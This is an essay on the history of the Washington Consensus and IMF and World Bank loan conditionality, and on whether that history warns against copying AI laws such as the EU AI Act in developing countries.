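# The Washington Consensus as a warning about exporting AI governance templates

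## What was the Washington Consensus, and how did loans carry it?

The Washington Consensus is a list of ten economic reforms for Latin America that John Williamson, a British economist at a Washington think tank, drew up in 1989. The name now more commonly means the whole market-liberalizing programme that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank promoted through their loans in the 1980s and 1990s. Critics say the two institutions pressed one set of policies on very different countries, and people now cite the Washington Consensus as a warning about governance templates for artificial intelligence. These templates are laws, sets of principles or policy frameworks that somebody writes in one place and other countries then copy or receive as a model. The warning concerns their use in the Global South, the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the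 Pacific. How good the warning is depends on what happened the first time, and people who retell that history often get the list, the dates and the role of the lenders wrong.

### The debt crisis and the list

Sims and Romero's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s* traces the crisis to the oil shocks of the 1970s, when large American banks took deposits from oil exporters and lent the money to Latin America. The region's foreign debt rose from $29 billion at the end of 1970 to $327 billion in 1982. Interest rates climbed worldwide, a recession followed, and in August 1982 Mexico's finance minister told US officials and the head of the IMF that his country could no longer pay. Sixteen Latin American countries eventually rescheduled their debts. The IMF and other official lenders gave the debtors enough money to keep paying interest, and in return the debtors promised to close their budget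 deficits and restructure their economies. By 1989 the US government had accepted that the banks would never get all their money back. That year's Brady Plan, named after Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady, offered debtors a permanent cut in their debts in exchange for further reforms.

Williamson wanted Congress to support that plan. In *A Short History of the Washington Consensus*, Williamson (2009) recalls that he testified in the spring of 1989 that Latin American governments had earned debt relief by changing their policies, and that the congressmen did not believe him. A few weeks later, at a seminar in England, the economist Hans Singer challenged him to say which changes he meant. Williamson's employer, the Institute for International Economics, decided to hold a conference on the question, and he wrote a background paper to give the ten country studies a common standard. He later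 wrote that if he was making propaganda at all, it was for debt relief in Washington, not for reform in Latin America.

In the paper itself, Williamson (1990), in *What Washington Means by Policy Reform*, set out to report what Washington agreed on. "Washington" covered Congress and senior members of the administration, and also the technocrats of the IMF, the World Bank, the Federal Reserve, the government's economic agencies and the think tanks. He marked the places where he disagreed with the view he was reporting. He preferred public ownership for some services, such as water supply, and he thought the general hostility to subsidies went too far. The ten items were these:

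1. **Fiscal discipline.** Governments should end large and lasting budget deficits, which feed inflation, payments crises and capital flight.
2. **Public spending priorities.** Money should move from indiscriminate subsidies to basic health, education and infrastructure.
3. **Tax reform.** The tax base should be broad and marginal rates moderate.
4. **Interest rates.** Markets should set them, and they should stay above inflation.
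5. **A competitive exchange rate.** The currency should be cheap enough for exports to grow, and no cheaper.
6. **Trade liberalization.** Governments should replace import licences with tariffs and bring protection down, at a pace that remained open to debate.
7. **Foreign direct investment.** Governments should let foreign firms set up or buy businesses in the country.
8. **Privatization.** The state should sell its enterprises, on the belief that private owners manage them better.
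9. **Deregulation.** Governments should remove the rules that keep new firms out of a market.
10. **Property rights.** Legal title should be secure and, in Williamson's later gloss, within the means of people in the informal economy.

Item seven covers foreign investment in factories and companies. It does not call for full capital-account opening, which would also let loans, deposits and portfolio money cross the border freely, though some people include that in the Washington Consensus. Williamson saw little support in Washington for making it a priority in countries that ought to keep their savings at home. At the conference, Stanley Fischer, then the World Bank's chief economist, feared that much of Washington did want free capital flows and had not yet addressed the subject. Fischer had a point, because by the mid-1990s the IMF was urging countries to open their capital accounts. Williamson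 called that policy terrible and held it mainly responsible for the Asian crisis of 1997.

The ninth item, deregulation, has also been interpreted too broadly. Williamson explained that it concerned barriers to entry and exit, not safety or environmental rules or price regulation where competition is missing. The 1990 paper does not state this exemption explicitly. It quotes a list of Latin American controls on new firms, investment, prices, imports and dismissals, which is broader than "entry and exit" but does not include safety or environmental rules. The distinction between these controls and safety rules matters for any comparison with AI laws, because many of those laws add safety rules of a kind that the Consensus never set out to remove.

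The list also differs from plain austerity. Williamson meant to be neutral about the size of the state, and the second item favours spending on clinics and primary schools. According to Sims and Romero, many debtor governments did the opposite in the 1980s, when they kept the subsidies to state enterprises and cut spending on health, education and infrastructure.

### The loans came first

Structural adjustment lending, in which the IMF or the World Bank lends money in return for economic policy reforms, began nine years before the Washington Consensus was written down in 1989. The usual account reverses this order and has the lenders enforcing policies that Washington had already set out. The lending goes back to a speech that the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, gave in the Philippines in May 1979. The Bretton Woods Project's *Africa and the making of adjustment* (2008) credits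 Ernest Stern, the vice president for operations, with persuading McNamara to offer loans to countries that would reorganize their economies around exports. The second oil shock then left many governments short of foreign currency, which McNamara saw as a chance to lend more and Stern as a chance to promote his policy framework.

The World Bank signed its first structural adjustment loan, with Turkey, in March 1980. According to the Bank's timeline, Stern had suggested a month earlier that his colleagues not advertise a proposed loan to Turkey as structural adjustment lending. The IMF was already attaching policy conditions to its credits, including in a programme for Mexico that began in 1977.

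Williamson drew on this practice for his list. He noted that the IMF had long put fiscal discipline at the centre of its programmes, and he inferred the World Bank's view on the pace of import liberalization from the timetables in its adjustment loans. His list therefore summarized lenders' existing demands at least as much as it guided later ones.

### One loan, step by step: Mexico in 1982

Conditionality means making a loan, or its instalments, depend on policy changes by the borrower. *The Mexican Crisis*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, follows one case almost day by day.

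It began with a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of the foreign currency it needs for imports and debts. Mexico had borrowed against its future oil income. When oil prices slid in 1981, the public sector borrowed a record $18.3 billion abroad that year. More than half of the new debt was short-term, and a large repayment fell due in August 1982. The peso had already lost over 40 percent of its value in one week that February, and Mexicans were moving their deposits out of the country. The United States and a group of central banks arranged an emergency loan of $1.85 billion on condition that Mexico was actively negotiating with the IMF, so Mexico was under pressure to accept a programme before the IMF had agreed to one.

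The negotiators largely agreed on what kind of adjustment Mexico needed but disagreed about how much. The government was running a deficit of about 15 percent of GDP. IMF staff insisted that nobody would finance a deficit much above 6 percent in 1983, and the Mexicans insisted that they could not go much below 10 percent without ruining the economy. According to the Fund's history, each side understood that both arguments were correct. They compromised on a ceiling of 8 percent by assuming that foreign lenders would put in $5 billion. A Mexican official then drafted the letter of intent, which sets out the policies a borrowing government undertakes to follow.

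That draft failed. On 1 September President José López Portillo nationalized the banks, imposed exchange controls and blamed foreign creditors, including the IMF, for the crisis. A week later the finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, and the IMF's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, agreed on a memorandum of principles instead. Under these principles, Mexico should cut its deficit as a share of GDP by more than half, reduce subsidies, keep wage growth consistent with lower inflation, let interest rates rise, and make its exchange rate competitive. All of these except wage restraint correspond to items on the list Williamson wrote seven years later.

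In October the IMF also asked for prior actions, which are reforms a government must complete before the lender approves or pays out a loan. One was a rise in the heavily subsidized price of petrol. The IMF wanted a commitment to end the dual exchange rate, a timetable for clearing overdue payments, and the agreement of both the outgoing and the incoming president's teams. Silva Herzog and the central bank's governor signed the final letter on 10 November and released it to the press, an unusual step at the time. The letter committed Mexico to cutting the deficit from 16.5 percent of GDP to 8.5 percent in one year. De Larosière then told the commercial banks that he would not take the loan to the IMF's Executive Board until they had promised $5 billion in new money.

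The IMF's share was $1.3 billion in 1983 and similar amounts in each of the next two years. The IMF normally released such money in roughly equal quarterly instalments, each dependent on performance criteria, the measurable targets in the agreement. If a government missed a target, the payments stopped unless the Executive Board granted an explicit waiver. Other creditors watched the results too. When Mexico's official creditors met in Paris in June 1983, Fund staff briefed them in detail on the programme's progress, according to the IMF's history.

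Lenders stopped payment less often than these rules suggest. *Conditionality and the Political Economy of Policy Reform in Latin America* (Gunatilaka, 1997) studied six countries and found that the IMF and the World Bank were reluctant or unable to punish borrowers' many failures to meet loan conditions. In Ecuador, the World Bank did not punish widespread breaches, partly out of sympathy after an earthquake, but more because its country staff were under pressure to spend.

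IMF lending from 1985 to 2014 carried 55,465 policy conditions across 1,550 programmes, or about 36 each, according to a count by Kentikelenis and colleagues reported in Daoud, Herlitz and Subramanian (2020), *Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs*. About 87 percent dealt with macroeconomic imbalances, and 822 aimed explicitly at reducing poverty, roughly one for every two programmes. The World Bank added its own conditions. In Mexico alone, it made 13 adjustment loans, worth about $6 billion, between 1986 and 1992. Borrowers signed letters and agreements rather than Williamson's ten points, and the targets in these documents could be far more detailed than his list and could differ from it.

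### How the name got away from its author

Naim (1999), in *Fads and Fashion in Economic Reforms*, described the Washington Consensus as a global brand name that people used with little regard for its content. It caught on partly because Soviet communism had just collapsed and many politicians were looking for a replacement set of ideas. It offered ministers a plan of action and the prospect of foreign money, and in his view loan conditions made it irresistible. By the end of the 1990s, commentators were applying the label to reforms in Russia, Argentina, Romania and South Korea that sometimes had nothing else in common.

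Williamson (2000), in *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, collected examples of what others now meant by the term, from "bashing of the state" to a new imperialism. He conceded that most of his reforms did shrink the role of government, because Latin American states in the 1980s controlled more than almost anyone by then thought wise. According to the economist Ravi Kanbur, whom Williamson cited, IMF and World Bank staff saw themselves as fighting entrenched state control, so they opened negotiations by demanding more liberalization than they expected to get, and people in the borrowing countries mistook these demands for the doctrine itself.

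Williamson thought it reasonable to extend the name "Washington Consensus" to whatever policies the IMF and the World Bank were pursuing, even though these came to differ from his list on exchange rates and capital flows. But he rejected its use as a synonym for market fundamentalism, the belief that markets can handle everything. He had little success keeping the meanings separate. After he carefully distinguished them at a conference in Havana, Fidel Castro told the audience that Williamson disagreed with the Washington Consensus on two points.

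Williamson regretted using the word "Washington". Some Latin American reformers felt he had undercut them at home, because the name suggested they were carrying out foreign orders. Richard Feinberg, a discussant at the 1989 conference, had proposed "universal convergence", which Williamson came to think was a better term. In a 2018 interview in *The Washington Consensus in History* (Schuler, Williamson and Yee, 2020; the second interviewer is his daughter Theresa), he said that tying reform to Washington had hurt the cause under George W. Bush and did so again under Donald Trump.

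### Who wrote the reforms?

The economist Frances Stewart told Williamson that the name he had chosen revealed that Washington was imposing its policies on everyone else. He answered, as he repeated to Schuler and colleagues, that the IMF and the World Bank lack the power to dictate even to the smallest countries. He attributed the reforms to an intellectual convergence that followed the failure of socialism. In September 1989 Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF, spoke of a "silent revolution" in developing countries' own attitudes, a remark that the IMF later placed at the front of its official history. Both men had reasons to prefer this explanation to one in which Washington imposed the reforms.

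Gunatilaka's comparison is a better test. She identified the turning point in each country's economic policy and asked whether loan conditions had brought it about, counting only conditions that made a government do what it would not otherwise have done. Neither Bolivia in 1985 nor Argentina in 1989 had an IMF or World Bank programme in operation when it changed course. Chile's military government had changed course in the mid-1970s for its own reasons. In Mexico, the World Bank's conditions often described steps the government had already taken or announced, and the Bank dropped or never raised others because they were politically awkward. Conditions did influence policy in Colombia, together with a strong exporters' lobby. In Ecuador, pressure over interest rates and trade in food crops set off a general retreat from reform. Gunatilaka concluded that a political leadership that wanted the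 reforms mattered most.

The details of the 1982 negotiation show much the same pattern. Silva Herzog believed that Mexico needed to adjust, and his main opponents were his own president and the new head of the central bank. The IMF mostly added a numerical target and a deadline.

Even locally written reforms were shaped partly from abroad. Argentina's government changed course when no foreign creditor would lend to it. Gunatilaka gives that refusal a pivotal role, so a lack of credit, rather than loan conditions, pushed the government to reform. Many of the officials who designed the reforms had studied free-market economics at North American universities, and some had worked at the IMF or the World Bank. The loan documents can't show who wrote the reforms, because their format presents the borrower as the author. For instance, the preamble to the World Bank's *Loan Agreement (Structural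 Adjustment Loan)* (1980) with Turkey describes the reforms as a programme that Turkey was already undertaking.

The evidence comes from six Latin American cases. Mexico owed so much that its creditors feared a default, and in 1986 it used that fear to win unusually generous terms. Few borrowers could do the same. Daoud and colleagues note that governments in sub-Saharan Africa negotiated with the IMF from a weaker position, although their poverty sometimes earned them gentler treatment. "Imposed" may be a fair word for what happened to some of these governments, and the Latin American cases cannot rule that out.

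## Did the reforms fail, and was uniformity to blame?

By the early 2000s even supporters of the Washington Consensus, in the broad sense, admitted that growth had fallen short of their hopes. Rodrik (2006), in *Goodbye Washington Consensus, Hello Washington Confusion?*, examined the record, drawing on a World Bank review of the 1990s. Output collapsed in the former communist countries, and in many of them it was still below its 1990 level more than a decade later. Growth in sub-Saharan Africa did not take off. Income per head in Latin America grew more slowly in the 1990s than it had between 1950 and 1980, under the protectionist policies that the reforms replaced. Argentina, which reformers had held up as a model, crashed in 2002. China and India meanwhile grew fast with high trade barriers, little privatization and extensive industrial policy.

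Critics draw three conclusions from this record and often merge them. Some say that the policies were bad. Others say that the policies were reasonable but that lenders should not have given the same ones to every country. Still others object to lenders imposing policies at all. These claims are separate, since a policy can be good or bad whether a government chose it freely or a lender imposed it. They also call for different remedies. If the policies were simply bad, a better list of policies would solve the problem, and we would learn little from the history about templates as such.

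### Stiglitz's charges and the IMF's reply

Stiglitz (1998) made versions of all three complaints in *More Instruments and Broader Goals*, a lecture he gave in Helsinki as the World Bank's chief economist. He accepted much of the programme, saying that privatization was important and that nobody can invest sensibly when prices double every year. He criticized what the programme omitted and how governments carried it out.

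Stiglitz's first argument was that reformers took for granted institutions that many countries lacked. The textbook case for markets assumes both private property and competition, but reformers had worked on property and neglected competition. If a government sells a state monopoly without a regulator in place, the result is a private monopoly that may charge even more. Freer trade does little for consumers if one company controls the imports. Russia privatized a large part of its economy but did little to promote competition, and the economy collapsed. China spread competition without privatizing its state enterprises and grew at double-digit rates. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence on its own, and Stiglitz allowed for "other factors" in Russia.

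He also thought that governments had reformed too fast and in the wrong order. Thailand lifted its restrictions on bank lending for real estate before it had a better way to supervise the banks' risks, and the money that flowed into property helped cause the 1997 crisis. Privatizing a monopoly before regulating it causes a similar problem, because the new owner will then fight regulation. He was more forgiving of the former communist countries. Nobody knew how long the chance for reform would last, so selling state firms quickly seemed a reasonable gamble at the time.

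Critics also charged that reformers treated low inflation and financial deregulation as goals in themselves, whatever their effect on living standards. Stiglitz found no evidence that inflation below 40 percent a year harmed growth. In 1995, only 22 developing countries had inflation above that level. More than half of developing countries, 71 in all, had inflation under 15 percent, and he saw little reason for them to prioritize lowering it further.

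Finally, borrowers had too little say. Economists sometimes flew into a country, checked a few indicators and recommended reforms within a couple of weeks. Stiglitz argued that policies last only if developing countries regard them as their own, and that no new consensus could be based on Washington. A lender can fairly easily monitor a loan condition such as an inflation target, but he thought it neither feasible nor desirable to monitor bank regulation or competition policy in the same way. If he was right, loan conditions were least suited to the reforms he considered most neglected.

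His book *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002) was much harsher and concentrated on the IMF, which he accused of market fundamentalism. As the Mail & Guardian reported, he argued that the IMF's demands for budget cuts and higher interest rates deepened recessions and pushed more people into poverty.

Rogoff (2002), then the IMF's director of research, replied in *An Open Letter to Joseph Stiglitz*. Blaming the IMF because its borrowers are in trouble, he wrote, is like noticing that there are more doctors where there are epidemics. Governments usually come to the IMF when investors no longer want their debt and their currency is losing value, and he thought borrowing more and printing more money would make things worse. He also argued that government failure was a far bigger problem than market failure in the developing world. He answers the charge about austerity better than he answers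 the other charges. He agreed that institutions were fundamental, and he said little about sequencing outside a crisis.

Thomas Dawson, the IMF's head of external relations, conceded more in a speech that summer. He accepted as broadly correct that the IMF and the US Treasury had pushed harder for free capital flows in the mid-1990s, and he admitted mistakes in the first response to the Asian crisis. But he pointed out that Thailand had its own reasons for liberalizing, because it wanted Bangkok to become a financial centre like Singapore. Thailand is therefore good evidence about the order of reforms, but much weaker evidence that outsiders imposed them. It also doesn't count against Williamson's own list, which did not include opening the capital account.

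### Looking for the constraint that binds

The IMF instead blamed the disappointing 1990s on governments not reforming enough. Rodrik quotes a 2005 IMF study of Latin America that called the reforms "uneven" and "incomplete", and a speech by the IMF's Anne Krueger titled "Meant Well, Tried Little, Failed Much". By then advisers had added many institutional reforms to the original ten. Rodrik's version of this longer list has 20 items, including anti-corruption measures, independent central banks and social safety nets.

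He objected that nobody could prove such advice wrong. If a country carries out fifteen of the reforms and doesn't grow, its advisers can blame the other five. He also thought the advisers confused principles with policies. Investors need to feel that their money is safe, for example, but a government can achieve that in more than one way. In China, local governments owned the township and village enterprises, and their stake in the profits gave them a reason to protect the businesses. Entrepreneurs who partnered with them were probably safer than they would have been with private shares and weak courts. South Korea and Taiwan entered world markets with export targets and subsidies, when a Western economist would have told them to cut import barriers.

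Rejecting uniform reforms could easily turn into the view that any policy will do. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) tried to avoid that with a method for finding the reform a country needs most. A poor economy has many distortions at once, and removing one can make another worse. Suppose a country protects both a finished product and its components with tariffs. If the government cuts only the tariff on components, the protected manufacturers become more profitable and expand, although the country was already making too much of their product. If the distortion is large enough, the country ends up worse off. Nobody can work out all these interactions in advance, so they recommend looking for the binding constraint, the one whose removal would have the largest direct effect.

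To find it, they used a simple model in which growth = σ × [r × (1 − τ) − ρ]. The return on investment is r, τ is the share of it that investors lose to taxes or expect to lose to expropriation, ρ is the cost of finance, and σ is how readily people postpone consumption when saving pays better. In this model, growth may be low because investment pays badly, investors can't keep what they earn, or finance costs too much. Each problem affects prices differently. When finance is the constraint, interest rates are high and borrowers compete for loans, whereas when returns are low, banks have money to spare and compete for borrowers.

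Brazil and El Salvador both reformed a great deal in the 1990s, and both then grew slowly. Their symptoms were close to opposite:

| | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Real lending rates, October 2001 | Highest of 16 Latin American countries | Lowest of the 16 |
| Banks' net interest margin | 11.5 percent | 3.7 percent |
| Foreign debt | 460 percent of exports (1998) | Under 30 percent of GDP |
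| Returns to schooling | About the highest in Latin America | Below the regional average |
| Diagnosis | Too little saving | Too few profitable projects |

Brazilian firms had more investment ideas than they could finance. The country borrowed abroad until lenders became worried, and its growth rose and fell with their willingness to lend. In El Salvador, banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow, so they lent to companies in neighbouring countries. Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money than before, but domestic saving fell by almost as much as these transfers rose, and investment hardly changed. Taxes and inflation were low, and the country ranked well on property rights and corruption. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that it lacked new lines of business after it lost its cotton industry and coffee fell into crisis.

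A cut in wasteful public spending raises national saving. In Brazil this should lower interest rates and let some of the waiting projects go ahead, but in El Salvador it would add to savings that the banks already struggled to lend. In 2002 the World Bank recommended a better investment climate as the way to raise Brazil's growth. A campaign to improve it could even backfire, because more firms would want to borrow the same limited savings, which would drive interest rates up. If the campaign included tax cuts, the government would save less too.

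The diagnoses are plausible, but nobody had tested them. Rodrik acknowledges that the one for El Salvador rests partly on ruling out the alternatives. The Dominican Republic's experience also gives the IMF's side some support. The country grew fast for a decade after quite modest reforms, helped by special arrangements for tourism and export factories. Then its neglected banking system failed, and the clean-up cost the government about 20 percent of GDP. Rodrik reasonably concludes that the binding constraint changes over time, but this also means that a government can't ignore the other reforms on the list for long.

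### Reform on paper

Even a well-chosen reform can fail if a government copies only its outward form. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry. The government sets up the agencies and structures of a working state, which hide how little has changed in what it can do. The paper also describes premature load bearing, in which outsiders routinely expect far too much of young institutions. The resulting failures weaken local learning and political support for change.

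They think donors encourage the pattern. In a passage that Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* quotes, they write that donors find it more attractive to measure success by money spent and reforms undertaken. Loan conditions seem especially open to this problem, because a lender can easily check that a parliament has passed a law by a certain date, but has much more trouble checking whether courts apply it.

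Russia's privatization, as Rodrik describes it, fits the idea of mimicry well, though he does not use the term. Russia introduced formal private ownership, as in the West, but minority shareholders found that their rights meant little without courts to enforce them. Almost any failed reform looks like mimicry in hindsight, however, so applying the concept properly requires separate evidence that the government lacked the capacity to carry out the reform.

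### What the growth numbers show

Rogoff's joke about doctors reflects a real statistical problem. Slow growth after a loan may come from the crisis that led to the loan, the loan itself or the policies attached to it. Economists have tried to separate these causes in several ways, none of them fully satisfactory.

*In Search of Reforms for Growth* (Easterly, 2019) recalls a 2005 study in which William Easterly found that repeated IMF and World Bank adjustment loans had no positive effect on policies or growth. Countries that borrow repeatedly probably have recurring problems, so this result can't show that the loans did harm. It is still awkward for the lenders, because the loans were meant to change policies.

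In his 2019 paper, Easterly set the loans aside and looked at policy outcomes from 1961 to 2015. He defined extreme values for five of them: inflation (above 40 percent, for example), the black-market premium on foreign currency, currency overvaluation, real interest rates and trade as a share of the economy. Until the early 1990s, over 35 percent of countries had at least one extreme value in a given year. By the end of the period, almost none did. He found that in the 92 countries with an extreme value at some point between 1980 and 1998, average growth per head rose from 0.7 percent a year in that period to 2.1 percent in 1999–2015. In the 52 countries without one, it fell from 2.3 to 1.7 percent.

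The improvement in policy outcomes predicts about 1.3 points of the 1.8-point rise in Africa's growth, and all of the rise in Latin America's. When Easterly ran the same exercise on the data available up to 1998, it predicted none of the improvement in either region. So Easterly and the other early pessimists read their data correctly but drew their conclusions too soon.

Easterly's regressions compare each country with itself over time and remove worldwide trends, and the main results hold when he controls for civil wars and commodity prices. But he makes no causal claim. Better growth may lead to better policy, and inflation above 40 percent is a symptom of crisis, so some of the correlation may only reflect the harm that crises do to growth. He had no good measures of privatization or deregulation, and he left out budget deficits. Moderately bad outcomes, such as inflation between 20 and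 40 percent, had no robust link with growth in most cases. Easterly notes that this could support the complaint that the Washington Consensus was too concerned with getting policies exactly right.

*The Washington consensus works* (Grier and Grier, 2021) makes the bolder claim that the reforms succeeded. The Griers looked for large, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom whose components roughly match the Washington Consensus policies, and found 49 in 141 countries between 1970 and 2015. The reformers were 16 percent richer ten years later, according to the highlights in Marginal Revolution's *The Washington Consensus Works* (2020). The Griers selected cases by reform, so a country doesn't count simply because it was in crisis and took a loan. But governments don't reform at random, and new leadership or the end of a war could raise both the index and the growth rate. Counting only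 reforms that lasted may also overstate the gains, because governments tend to abandon reforms that go badly.

Marco Marrazzo and Alessio Terzi found a smaller effect. They compared 23 large reforms with "synthetic" countries, which are weighted mixtures of real countries used to estimate what would have happened without the reform. Income per head was about 6 percent higher after ten years, with little gain at first. Developing Economics' *The Washington Counterfactual* (2021), a critique of both studies, points out that poverty tended to rise and health and education to worsen in the indebted countries that reformed in the 1980s and 1990s. The Griers' answer on incomes, reprinted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an advocacy group, is that Callais and Young (2023) studied the same 49 cases and found gains in every tenth of the income distribution. That finding doesn't settle what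 happened to health and education.

*Washington Consensus Reforms and Economic Performance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Archibong, Coulibaly and Okonjo-Iweala, 2020) examined privatization, fiscal discipline and trade openness. Growth per head in the reforming countries declined at first, in the 1980s and 1990s, and their economies then improved significantly over the next two decades. The long period makes it easier to separate the effects of the reforms from those of the crises that prompted them, since a crisis in 1985 should matter less to growth in 2010. But it also allows more time for other events to affect growth. By July 2002, for example, 26 poor countries were receiving debt relief worth over $40 billion in total, according to Horst Köhler, then head of the IMF.

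### Policies, uniformity or imposition?

The claim that the policies failed looks weaker than it did in 2006. There is now decent evidence that growth improves when a country ends very high inflation, a badly overvalued currency or severe trade barriers, although nobody has cleanly separated cause from effect. The evidence for the other policies is thinner. The Griers' index combines many reforms, so a good average result doesn't show that privatization or any other single reform worked.

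Imposition is harder to judge, because growth statistics do not record who chose a reform. Easterly found that repeated loans did not improve policies, and Gunatilaka found that loan conditions seldom decided policy in the Latin American countries she studied. Both findings suggest that lenders often failed to impose much. That is a good argument against conditionality as a tool, but it also makes it hard to blame slow growth on imposed policies. People can still object to imposition on democratic grounds, whatever happened to growth.

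A modest version of the complaint about uniformity has the strongest support. It applies to the order, speed and form of reforms, where Brazil, El Salvador and China are hard to reconcile with a single list. It does not apply to extremes, since inflation above 40 percent seems to be harmful almost everywhere. The average gain of 16 percent that the Griers found is compatible with this complaint, because an average can include countries that gained nothing. Still, the support comes from economic theory and a handful of cases, and none of these studies compares countries that received a standard package with countries that received a tailored one.

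The World Bank came to share this view in its 2005 review, which said there was "no unique universal set of rules". The agreement is less independent than it looks, since Rodrik discloses that one of his co-authors wrote two of the review's chapters. Rodrik had also been working with the review's lead author to bring the diagnostic approach into the Bank's work with individual countries, and he reported that it was very hard to get the Bank's economists to give up the standard list.

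## Who applies the lesson to AI governance, and on what evidence?

Very few writers on AI governance cite the Washington Consensus by name. Many more make a similar argument, that rich countries write the rules and poorer ones copy them without the means to make them work, but they usually draw on colonial history or the costs of European privacy law.

### The explicit comparisons

The You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Washington Consensus* argues that AI governance is still in its "Washington Consensus phase", in which regulators and industry representatives design universal rules with little input from the people affected. The entry treats the EU AI Act, American executive orders, voluntary company commitments and multilateral principles as a single framework, although a binding law and a voluntary promise have little in common. Its main example of harm involves a hypothetical developer in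 Lagos.

The entry has no named author, and its account of the history is unreliable. It adds capital-account opening to Williamson's list and leaves out his item on public spending. It also treats the failure of the reforms as settled, despite the later growth figures from Easterly and the Griers.

The AI comparison is not Stiglitz's, although much of this entry is about him. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) worry that labour-saving technology and winner-takes-all markets could reverse the gains poorer countries made by joining the world economy. That danger comes from the technology and would exist even if every country wrote its own AI law. Antara Haldar's 2024 Project Syndicate column, *Still Haunted by the Washington Consensus*, mentions AI only in a list of global challenges that includes climate change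 and pandemics.

Oybek Khodjaev, a former banker who dealt with the lenders, makes the most substantial comparison in *The Colonial Pattern* (2026). He never uses the words "Washington Consensus" or "structural adjustment", but he describes the practice. In the late 1990s he worked at the bank that financed Uzbekistan's cotton industry. Officials from international lenders arrived with timelines for privatization and for freeing prices. He found them capable and sincere, but they treated Uzbekistan as interchangeable with a dozen other post-Soviet republics. He sees the same structure in AI governance. In both cases, a few powerful actors write the rules, and others bear the costs and comply to get access to something they need, whether the lenders' money or the EU's large market.

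He argues that the AI Act's conformity assessments, which high-risk systems must pass before sale, depend on technical auditors that most countries lack. That claim is specific enough to check. The Uzbek story is weaker evidence. He is confident that the reforms would have brought mass unemployment and rising food prices, but by his own account Uzbekistan resisted them. He therefore saw lenders offer a template, but did not see what happens when a country accepts one.

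### The template most of them have in mind

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a horizontal law, meaning it covers AI in all sectors of the economy. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in products such as medical devices. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage the risks, document how the systems work, make human oversight possible and show that they have met the requirements. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure, and most other uses carry no new duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

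The EU itself has had trouble putting the Act into practice. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) note that member states had until August 2025 to reach a series of governance milestones, but only eight of the 27 had formally designated enforcement bodies. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were also late. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due that August, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

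Other countries had already begun to copy the Act. Peru passed a risk-based AI law in July 2023, when the European one was still a draft. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024, and Turkey has proposed a law with much the same risk classes. All three borrowed the high-risk category before anyone had enforced it. They know less about how it works in practice than borrowers in the 1980s knew about the fiscal and trade policies lenders recommended, which other countries had tried. But a parliament can amend a bill far more easily than a finance minister can amend a loan agreement, and Brazil and Turkey can still learn from Europe's delay.

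### The same complaint, opposite remedies

Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, argues that African AI frameworks reproduce hierarchies from colonial rule. He examines the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria, and finds that they copy foreign models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing. He calls this regulatory mimicry. It differs from isomorphic mimicry, which is a complaint about missing capacity, because Effoduh would still object if Nigeria built a capable regulator and enforced a European-style law to the letter. He wants "epistemic sovereignty", meaning roughly that African societies should govern AI through their own concepts and values, such as Ubuntu, a philosophy that understands a person through relationships with others.

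A year earlier, *TWAILing AI Governance* (Effoduh and Mudeyi, 2025) compared imported AI norms to the legal codes that colonial powers transplanted into their colonies. It praised the African Union's strategy as "an act of defiance against digital coloniality", whereas the 2026 article faults the same strategy for mimicry. Both readings may be partly right, since a long document can borrow its principles from abroad and still demand control over African data. But if a scholar can read one text both ways, the text alone is poor evidence of mimicry. It would help to know who drafted the strategy and which alternatives they rejected.

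Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* has some evidence of that kind for Nigeria. The country's 2025 strategy promises locally developed AI but states that a Google report, "AI Sprinters", guided it. That report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which would bring customers to Google's cloud business. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the strategy workshop, and Google committed $2.1 million to a fund that supports the strategy. Ugwumba (2026) describes such arrangements as regulatory capture, in which companies co-author the frameworks meant to govern them. A company supplied much of the outside influence in this case, so a government that avoids copying Brussels may still end up with a template from a company it should be regulating.

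Just Security's remedy is more binding law. It recommends that African governments require equal minimum pay for outsourced AI workers and mental health care for content moderators, and regulate where companies store African training data. Effoduh and Mudeyi also approve of Nigeria's requirement that certain data stay in the country. They want the Global South to go further than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and claim the economic benefits of its own data.

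*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* also attacks the EU's "regulatory imperialism" but wants lighter rules. Bhatti wrote it in January 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies. The paper argues that EU-style laws burden small firms with compliance costs, tie up scarce officials and restrict the movement of data across borders. It recommends flexible rules and regional cooperation, and it praises India and South Africa for exploring the use of sector-specific rules and existing law instead of an AI Act. Just Security recommends storing data at home as a protection, but this is one of the practices ITIF most wants countries to avoid.

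Much of ITIF's evidence comes from Europe. One study it cites found that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26 percent less data than American ones, and another found that European firms' profits fell by 8.1 percent on average. For the Global South, it cites an estimate that data restrictions cut gross output by 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR took effect only in 2018, so laws modelled on it can explain little of that loss. ITIF also reports that data transfers out of African countries continue much as before, with added paperwork. Cape Verde's regulator authorized more than 1,300 transfers in 2022 and issued no fines. The paperwork is a fair complaint, but the continued transfers are hard to reconcile with the claim that copied privacy laws have cut these economies off from the data trade. It is too early for anyone to have measured the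 economic effects of copied AI laws.

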